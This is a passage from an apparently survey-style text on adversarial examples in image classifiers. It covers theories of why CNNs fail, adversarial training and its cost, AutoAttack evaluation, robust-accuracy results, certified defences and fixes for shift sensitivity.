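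Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. Suppose a network's predictions differ from all of those labels. The wrong labels would then account for about a quarter of its apparent errors if its measured error rate is 23%, and more than half if the rate is 10.7%, like PE's. As networks improve, wrong labels may therefore account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

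Relabelling also changes comparisons between networks. *DINOv3* reports 90.4% for both PE and DINOv3 on ReaL, a revised set of labels for the same validation images, although PE leads by 0.9 points on the original labels. A one-point difference between leading networks may therefore be weak evidence of which makes fewer real mistakes.

Wrong labels can't explain the largest failures. Every image in ImageNet-A was checked by hand, and Borji still found a large gap on ObjectNet after allowing for the dataset's faults. The hospital networks lost accuracy when the source of the X-rays changed, which a constant rate of wrong labels would not cause. Label errors do complicate any test of an error detector. If a network confidently gives the right answer for a mislabelled photograph, the test counts that answer as a confident error that the detector missed.

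## Theories of why these errors exist and whether they can be removed

Whether a better CNN could avoid these errors depends on what causes them. If adversarial errors come from too little training data, more data should remove them. If they come from patterns that help to classify images, a network can avoid the errors only by giving up some of those useful patterns. Researchers have defended both views. The linear account that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 is compatible with either, since it explains how small changes to an image add up but not why a network learns the weights it does.

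### Errors in random noise imply errors close by

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial errors are to be expected, given how often networks err on noisy images. Let x₀ be a correctly classified image with n pixel values. Noise adds to each value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a weighted sum, and lies at a Euclidean distance d from x₀.

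The network errs only when the noise carries the image at least d in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Movement in other directions makes no difference. The movement in any one fixed direction is also normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are, so

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, rearranging gives

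d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise is much longer because it changes every pixel. Its typical length is σ√n, which for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The network therefore classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly even though the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. With only three values per image, the typical noise length would be 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

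Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error with a repeated-step attack. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lay close to the predicted line. In one case, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. The formula puts the nearest error of that kind at a distance of 0.25, and the attack found one at 0.19. An attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024. The formula therefore gives the right scale for a particular confusion, but the nearest error of any kind can be much closer.

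A related bound holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, of all the regions that contain a share μ of the noisy copies, a region with a flat boundary lies farthest from the rest. So if μ is below one half, the median distance ε* from a noisy copy to its nearest error satisfies

ε* ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit. Their boundaries had nearly the best possible shape, so errors could be moved much farther from noisy images only by reducing the error rate in noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had worked mainly by reducing that rate. But keeping the median distance above 5 at σ = 0.6 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

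The bound applies to noisy images, not to the clean originals, so exceptions are possible. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes but classified only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes and makes its boundary far from flat. The argument also does not explain why networks misclassify noisy images.

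### Ordinary errors on hard images, adversarial errors on easy ones

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that adversarial errors differed from ordinary errors in a fully controlled task, which suggests that they are not simply ordinary errors that an attacker has searched for. A program drew curves on a 60 × 60 grid, and a ResNet-34 had to decide whether each curve crossed itself. Because the program could compute the true answer for any curve, there were no wrong labels, and the team could generate 66 million training images, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet.

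They could also measure how hard an image was by finding the smallest change to the program's settings that changed the true answer. The network was right on 98.75% of test images. Of its errors, 53% lay within the smallest distance they measured from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. Many of the errors were on curves that a person would also find hard to judge. A hard-to-notice attack on the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86% and caused errors almost everywhere, including on curves with one large, obvious loop.

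Kindermans and Staats attribute this to the attack producing images that the program would never draw. When they let the attacker change only the program's settings, so that every altered image was still a genuine curve, accuracy stayed at 94.8%. They then trained a network on images with added noise, so that its training data included slightly altered pixels. Its accuracy under the pixel attack was 92.84%, and the remaining errors again lay mostly near the true boundary.

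This last result agrees with Ford and colleagues, since training on noise reduced both errors in noise and adversarial errors. The curves contradict the simpler idea that a network with very few errors on clean images must also have few adversarial errors. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the remedy to work as well on photographs. Training on noise had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even with curves, when they doubled the resolution and scaled the attack to match, accuracy fell to 88.52%, because a larger image has far more directions in which to leave the familiar region.

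### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks respond to patterns that really do occur more often in one class than another, but that people don't notice. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

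E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such a feature, because the training penalty depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

To test whether such features exist, the team took each image in the CIFAR-10 training set, chose a target class at random, and altered the image slightly until a trained network classified it as that class. They then gave the image the target class as its label, so a slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". A person would find nothing in these images that matched their labels, yet a new network trained on them classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Guessing would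 give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

In a stricter version, the target class depended on the original class, so every dog image might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on the visible animal would learn to classify dogs as cats and get almost every ordinary test image wrong. The network classified 43.7% of those images correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the small alterations.

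The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks. If the patterns are in the photographs, different networks will learn many of the same ones, so an attack on one network will work on others. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

Two replies question how much the relabelled images prove. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint traces of visible features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment. The stricter version is harder to explain this way, because the traces would have to outweigh the clearly visible features of the original object, such as a dog. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested the non-robust features with methods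 that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. On CIFAR-10, the worst of four methods reached only 31% of the accuracy it achieved with complete images, while the worst result with robust features was 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts that suit training with labels, not real information about objects. That is a fair objection to calling them real features, but most image classifiers train with labels, so they can still use these shortcuts.

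Visible and invisible patterns may also be less distinct than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look like noise on their own but are entangled with meaningful ones.

### Attacks that exploit one network's quirks

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example uses such patterns, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that don't. The method alters an image so that one network misclassifies it while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, still classify it correctly. These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas examples from an ordinary attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated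 the stricter relabelling experiment with these examples, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, so the alterations contained almost nothing that another network could learn from.

Nakkiran also showed that training alone can make a network vulnerable to small adversarial changes. The task was to tell nearly all-black images, with pixel values near −1, from nearly all-white ones, with values near +1. One label in ten was deliberately wrong. A simple weighted sum can separate them even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet-18 that trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image when pixels moved by 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

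The share of each type depends on the attacker's budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four extra copies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each successful attack moved the copies' average prediction. They divided this shift by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. A result near 1 means the attack changed something all the copies respond to, and a result near 0 means it exploited a quirk of one network. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1.

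| Budget per pixel | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Quirks account for most successful attacks on the ordinary network at the smallest perturbation budget and almost none at 8/255. The percentages for the adversarially trained network are based on far fewer successful attacks, because it still classified 61.6% of images correctly at 8/255, compared with only 0.7% for the ordinary network.

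The two types also respond to different remedies. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose penalty stays low when the weights shift a little. At a budget of 3/255, it cut the share of quirks from 39.6% to 16.2%. It did not increase the size of the change needed to manipulate the shared patterns, whereas adversarial training roughly quadrupled it. Quirks are also easier to undo by transforming the image, which matters for detection. When the team flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured examples built by Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with only 4.5% for ordinary adversarial examples made with a large budget.

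### Shift invariance as a cause

None of these explanations depends on convolution, and Szegedy and colleagues first measured transfer in networks without it. The way a CNN handles shifts may still matter, because sensitivity to small shifts causes natural errors and invariance to shifts may make attacks easier.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Vasu Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two images. One has a single white dot, with value 1, on a grey background of zeros. The other has a black dot, with value −1, in the same place. A weighted sum that can use position can put all its weight on that one pixel. An attacker then has to erase the dot to reach the boundary, which is a change of length 1.

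Now require the same answer wherever the dot appears, with shifts wrapping around the edges. The best weighted sum then gives every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the total of all the pixels, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. If the image has n pixels, subtracting 1/n from each of them brings the total for the white dot down to 0. The length of that change is

√(n × 1/n²) = 1/√n.

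For an image of 28 × 28 pixels this is 1/28, or about 0.036. Each pixel changes by 1/784, too little to see, and the white dot is still there. The gap between the classes has shrunk from 2 to 2/√n, and it shrinks further as images get larger. Singla and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a very wide two-layer CNN learns the same boundary, and they found that a trained CNN of ordinary width behaved similarly.

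Their best test on real images used eight MNIST networks that differed only in the amount of padding around the image. The network with no padding gave a shifted digit the same label 18% of the time, and the one with full padding did so 98% of the time. The more consistent networks were easier to attack. On ImageNet, AlexNet was less consistent under shifts and more robust than newer CNNs, and vision transformers differed from ResNets in the same way. Those comparisons are weaker evidence, since the networks also differ in depth, training and accuracy.

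The effect also depends on the images. When each class consisted of 50 random patterns, the average change needed to fool a shift-invariant CNN was 0.033, compared with 0.113 for a fully connected network. When the classes consisted of regular waves, the CNN was more robust, at 0.272 compared with 0.129. A shifted wave is a mixture of the same two basic waves, whereas a shifted random pattern is a new pattern that the classifier must also handle. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when it brings the classes closer together. An engineer who redesigns a CNN to withstand shifts should therefore retest it against attacks.

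### More features than neurons

Recent explanations look at how a network stores what it has learned. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet summarises each image in 512 numbers and must then score 1,000 classes. If each class, or each feature such as "fur" or "wheel", has its own direction in the space of those numbers, there is not enough room for all the directions to be perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. Measuring feature j along its own direction gives

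reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features and represents interference. On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each one by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The arithmetic resembles the linear account, but here the overlaps determine which directions do harm.

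Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using small artificial networks for which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. Attacks found by gradient search pointed in almost exactly the predicted directions. When the network had as many internal numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Whether attacks transferred between two networks depended on whether the networks had arranged their features alike. The transfer rate rose from 5% when the training data left the arrangement free to 98% when correlations in the data fixed it.

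The evidence from image classifiers is less clear-cut. Stevinson and colleagues mostly used vision transformers, and varied the amount of overlap by narrowing the last layer before classification. When that layer had 2 numbers to represent CIFAR-10's 10 classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 numbers, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They therefore describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial errors.

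Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, increasing superposition made networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They found indirect signs of the same link in ResNet-18, where a separate network could more easily break down the activity of robust versions into individual features. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real CNN, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability it explains. If superposition is the main cause, they point out, making a network robust unavoidably means giving up some capability, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. Making the network larger might compensate for that loss, though nobody knows how many features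 a photograph classifier would need room for.

### A theorem about accuracy and robustness

The best-known argument for an unavoidable price is a theorem that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a distribution of data with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and k weak ones:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise
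- x₂ to xₖ₊₁ are independent normal variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, k = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right class 95% of the time, while a single weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features is right 99.87% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy should rely on them. An attacker who can change each value by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The same average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it.

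By the theorem, no cleverer classifier escapes this. If a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against changes of 2η or more is at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

When p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% accuracy can have at most 1.9%. At 95% accuracy the limit rises to 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature.

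The proof uses two kinds of input that a classifier cannot tell apart. The first is an unaltered input from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so that x₁ = +1 while the weak features point to −1. The second is an input from class +1 with a correct strong feature, whose weak features an attacker has reversed. A highly accurate classifier must label the first −1, so it must also label the second −1, which is an error. Attacked inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as unaltered inputs with a wrong one, which gives the factor p/(1 − p).

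The theorem's assumptions may not hold for natural images. It assumes that the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time, and that the attack is large enough to make one class's weak features indistinguishable from the other's. But a person can still recognize the dog in an attacked photograph, so enough information to classify it has survived the attack. More generally, if any two possible images from different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel, there is a classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness to changes of up to ε per pixel. It gives every point within ε of a possible image that image's class.

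Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting, close to their theoretical model, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. In Nakkiran's example with black and white images, a robust rule also existed, but the network didn't learn it. These examples show that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on the data, though they don't prove that photographs are free of it. Any loss of accuracy measured in today's robust networks could therefore reflect a shortage of data or a poor training method as easily as a fundamental limit.

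### Which errors better data or training could remove

Errors should be easiest to remove if they come from overfitting or unfamiliar inputs. If a network has memorised wrong labels, correcting the labels or stopping training earlier should help. If attacks succeed by moving inputs outside the region that training covered, training on a wider range of inputs should help. Both predictions held in controlled tasks. In photographs, these flaws matter mainly when attackers are limited to very small perturbations, so removing them would still leave many other attacks possible.

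Training on more photographs of the usual kind would not remove errors caused by predictive patterns that are unfamiliar to people, because the network would only learn those patterns better. Training has to penalise their use, as adversarial training does. How much accuracy this loses depends on how well a network can do using only the patterns people can see, and people's own performance suggests that it can do very well. The superposition theory predicts that removing errors would require a larger network, and the shift invariance theory predicts that it would make the network less stable when images are shifted. An engineer might accept either.

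Only two of the results are strict limits. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues assumes a structure in the data that nobody has shown photographs to have. The isoperimetric bound applies to any classifier, but only around noisy images and only while the classifier still gets some of them wrong. When the noise is so heavy that people can't recognise the object either, some errors will always remain, so most of the noisy images will have an error nearby. None of these theories proves that adversarial errors are inevitable for clean, recognisable photographs.

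Natural errors close to a true boundary may be harder to remove in practice. Kindermans and Staats's curve classifier was 89.35% accurate with about 33,000 training images, 97.95% with 2 million, and 98.75% with 66 million. The last increase in data, about 33-fold, removed only two-fifths of the remaining errors, even though the task had two classes and perfect labels.

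## Trials of prevention: what has improved and what it costs

No theory shows that errors on clean, recognisable photographs are inevitable, so engineers can only find out how many are preventable by trying to prevent them. Most of the progress against attacks has come from adversarial training, whose standard form Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017. Since then, robust accuracy on small photographs has risen from under half to about three-quarters, but achieving this has taken more computing and reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Reducing sensitivity to shifts requires separate methods.

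### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average penalty small. Adversarial training instead minimises the worst penalty that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Here f is the network with weights θ, L is the penalty, x is an image with label y, and δ is a change of at most ε to each pixel value. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Neither has an exact solution for a deep network, so training approximates both. In the usual recipe for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, each round has five steps:

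1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate the gradient of the penalty with respect to the pixels, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the penalty.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has made ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the penalty on the resulting images.

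The adjusted network may no longer fall for the old adversarial examples, so the next round has to compute new ones.

The attack accounts for most of the computing. Suppose one forward pass takes one unit of computation. Tracing the gradient back to the pixels takes about one more, and calculating the gradients of the weights takes another, so an ordinary training step takes about 3 units. Each attack move needs only the first two operations, so ten moves take about 20 units. Updating the weights then takes 6 if, as is common, the update uses both the clean and the attacked copy of each image. The total of 26 is almost nine times that of an ordinary step, in line with the ninefold figure that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give for a ten-step attack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

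Training with a one-step attack would avoid most of this extra computation, but it can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method had 61.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, the same method produced a network with 84.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The network had learned to withstand the one-step attack but not stronger ones, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. A modified one-step method reached 42.4% robust accuracy.

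### How researchers test a defence

Many early defences looked strong because they made errors harder to find without removing them. For example, if a network first rounds its pixel values, tiny changes usually have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. An attack that approximates the gradient, or doesn't use it, may still find an error close to the original image.

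AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks to reduce this risk. Two take repeated steps and set their own step sizes, one aiming for any wrong class and the other for particular wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class. The fourth, called Square, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

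*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows why testing robustness with one attack is not enough. It reports results for a ResNet-152 trained on faces with a method meant to protect the privacy of its training data. At an attack budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the model's accuracy was 88.8% under the Square attack alone, 0.9% under either repeated-step attack, and 0% under all four attacks together.

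RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests many defences with AutoAttack at fixed budgets. Its *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, in a version from late 2020, lists three published defences with robust accuracies between 0% and 0.3% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, although their clean accuracies ranged from 89% to 94%. An ordinary network scored 0% under attack, and Madry and colleagues' network scored 44.0%, with a clean accuracy of 87.1%.

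*A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters* adds random noise and an edge-preserving filter to adversarial training, and reports second place among RobustBench defences under AutoAttack. This result warrants caution because RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each image. Attacks designed for the particular defence often break them.

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled other combinations of attacks and tested them on 13 defences. With enough queries, these matched or beat AutoAttack on ten defences when the budget limited the change to each pixel, and on at least twelve when it limited the Euclidean length of the change. Rankings also depended on the budget. When they varied the permitted Euclidean length on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least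 five places. A defence's leaderboard position is therefore a poor guide to how it would rank against an attacker who can make slightly larger changes.

### Robust accuracy today

The table gives recent AutoAttack results for CNNs and transformers. Robust accuracy is measured over all test images, including those the network gets wrong without an attack.

| Images and budget per pixel | Network | Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
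|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | CNN | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | CNN | 93.2% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | transformer | 93.3% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | transformer | 78.8% | 62.1% |
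| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 76.3% | 56.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | transformer | 76.9% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The two networks with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, lead the RobustBench rankings that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed in July 2026. The leaderboard no longer covers the latest work, since its newest network dated from 2024. ViT-L/2 comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. The ConvNeXt-L result was measured on 1,000 photographs and comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

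The fairest comparison of CNNs and vision transformers is in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), which used closely related training recipes for both. The CNN was slightly more robust on each dataset: WideResNet-28-10 beat ViT-B/2 by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 0.9 points on ImageNet. Replacing convolution with attention is therefore not a defence in itself. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes, such as reading in the image with convolutions instead of flat patches, significantly affected robustness.

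Two models can be almost equally robust under one measure of distance and far apart under another. When Huang and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2.0 instead of limiting the change to each pixel, ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy was 47.6% and ViT-B/16's was 55.8%. Neither model had been trained against that kind of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) also reports that testing with several measures reveals failures that testing with only one misses.

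Much of the improvement comes from synthetic training images made by diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Huang and colleagues compiled results for CIFAR-10 in which a WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million synthetic images had 91.1% clean and 63.4% robust accuracy. With 20 million images and longer training, it had 92.4% and 67.3%. When they also trained the classifier to make its internal representation resemble the diffusion model's, clean accuracy rose by another 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.6.

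Scale helped more on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g/14 on a web collection of over a billion images. They reduced computation by using images only 84 pixels wide and short attacks for most of the training, then training briefly on larger images. No CNN in the table had comparable training, so ViT-g/14's lead is not evidence against convolution.

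### Accuracy lost on ordinary images

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 robust networks on RobustBench, using reference values that included the best and median ordinary networks for each dataset from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. Bunzel also matched robust networks by hand with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

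| Images and budget | Robust networks | Compared with the best ordinary network | Compared with the same or a related architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The comparison with the best network exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that network may also be larger or have more training data. Matching networks by architecture gives a fairer comparison, but 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a result for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points, while the other averages change by at most about half a point.

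Two other choices probably make the loss of clean accuracy look too small. Bunzel's ordinary ImageNet networks used an older training recipe, although better ones exist, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks had extra training data. But the averages include networks from as far back as 2018, and newer networks lose less. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

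The average robust network on ImageNet is 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under attack is 46.7%, compared with about 0%. By Goodfellow's threshold, it makes fewer errors overall only if more than 8.5/(8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of its inputs are attacks. Few operators could show that they face so many, though an operator would accept a lower share if a successful attack did far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

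The trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't establish how much of this loss is unavoidable. Clean accuracy and robustness don't always move in opposite directions, and can even fall together. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, adds a penalty, weighted by a number β, when a network's predictions on the clean and attacked copies of an image differ. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, ViT-B/2's clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.7%.

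### What more computing would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far adversarial training could go with larger networks and more data. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, then fitted a formula for the penalty on attacked test images. With perfect synthetic images it reduces to

penalty = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E remains however large they become.

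According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. A larger run then reached 73.7%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

The long-range forecast was that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The paper's best network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates the formula across nearly nine powers of ten. It also assumes the same family of CNNs and the same training method, and a better method would change the formula's constants.

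Part of the predicted ceiling comes from the test itself. Three members of the team, along with GPT-4, classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people classifying them made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a different animal. The invalid images are not adversarial examples by the usual definition, which requires that a person still see the right answer.

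Assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.5%. Excluding the invalid images would raise it to 96.5%, and the network's from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three researchers are a small sample, and people also misclassify some clean CIFAR-10 images because they are only 32 pixels wide. Still, at least 1,902 of the network's errors were on images that the team judged recognisable, so faults in the test explain only a minority of the remaining errors.

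### Robust networks still divide images differently from people

A network whose labels don't change when images are altered slightly may still draw the boundary between two classes differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with generated images to which two robust networks gave different labels with high confidence. For example, one network might label an image a lion and the other a golden retriever. Ten people then chose between the same two labels.

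Each of the four networks used to make the images agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, even if the networks weren't guessing, because whichever label a person chose matched exactly one of the two networks being compared. None of the four did clearly better than the others, and the result was much the same for the images on which all ten people agreed.

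The 17 robust networks that took no part in making the images did better, but on average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training images, so it does not directly teach the network where a boundary should lie farther away. The images were made to be contentious, so these figures do not estimate disagreement on ordinary photographs.

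### Guarantees instead of attack tests

A certified defence proves that no change within a given distance can alter the answer, so no future attack can overturn the result. In randomised smoothing, the best-known method for large images, the system classifies many copies of an image with random noise of standard deviation σ, then gives the most common label. If that label wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

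R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function that Ford and colleagues used. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. In practice, the system estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet for changes up to a length of 0.5. By comparison, changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, so the guarantee covers much smaller changes than the AutoAttack tests do. Huang and colleagues add that certified defences often need much more computing for each image, or do worse than adversarial training against actual attacks.

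### Repairs for shifted images

Adversarial training leaves a CNN sensitive to an object's position. One way to reduce this sensitivity is to remove aliasing by blurring each feature map before the stride and choosing nonlinear steps that add little new fine detail. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, the alias-free version of ConvNeXt. Under the worst realistic one-pixel shift, its label changed on 2.7% of images, compared with 10.2% for ConvNeXt-T. AFC was 3.4 points less accurate on their 1,000 photographs, but the loss may be smaller in general, since its designers reported 82.1% accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set.

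Shifman and Weiss proposed a fix that leaves the network unchanged. It scores every 140 × 140 crop of a 224 × 224 image with a fixed rule and classifies only the highest-scoring crop. When the image shifts by a pixel, that crop usually remains in the frame and still has the highest score, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. Even a random filter works as the rule, because the rule only has to give the same crop the same score every time and doesn't have to find the object.

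If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it survives every shift of up to Δ pixels is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²,

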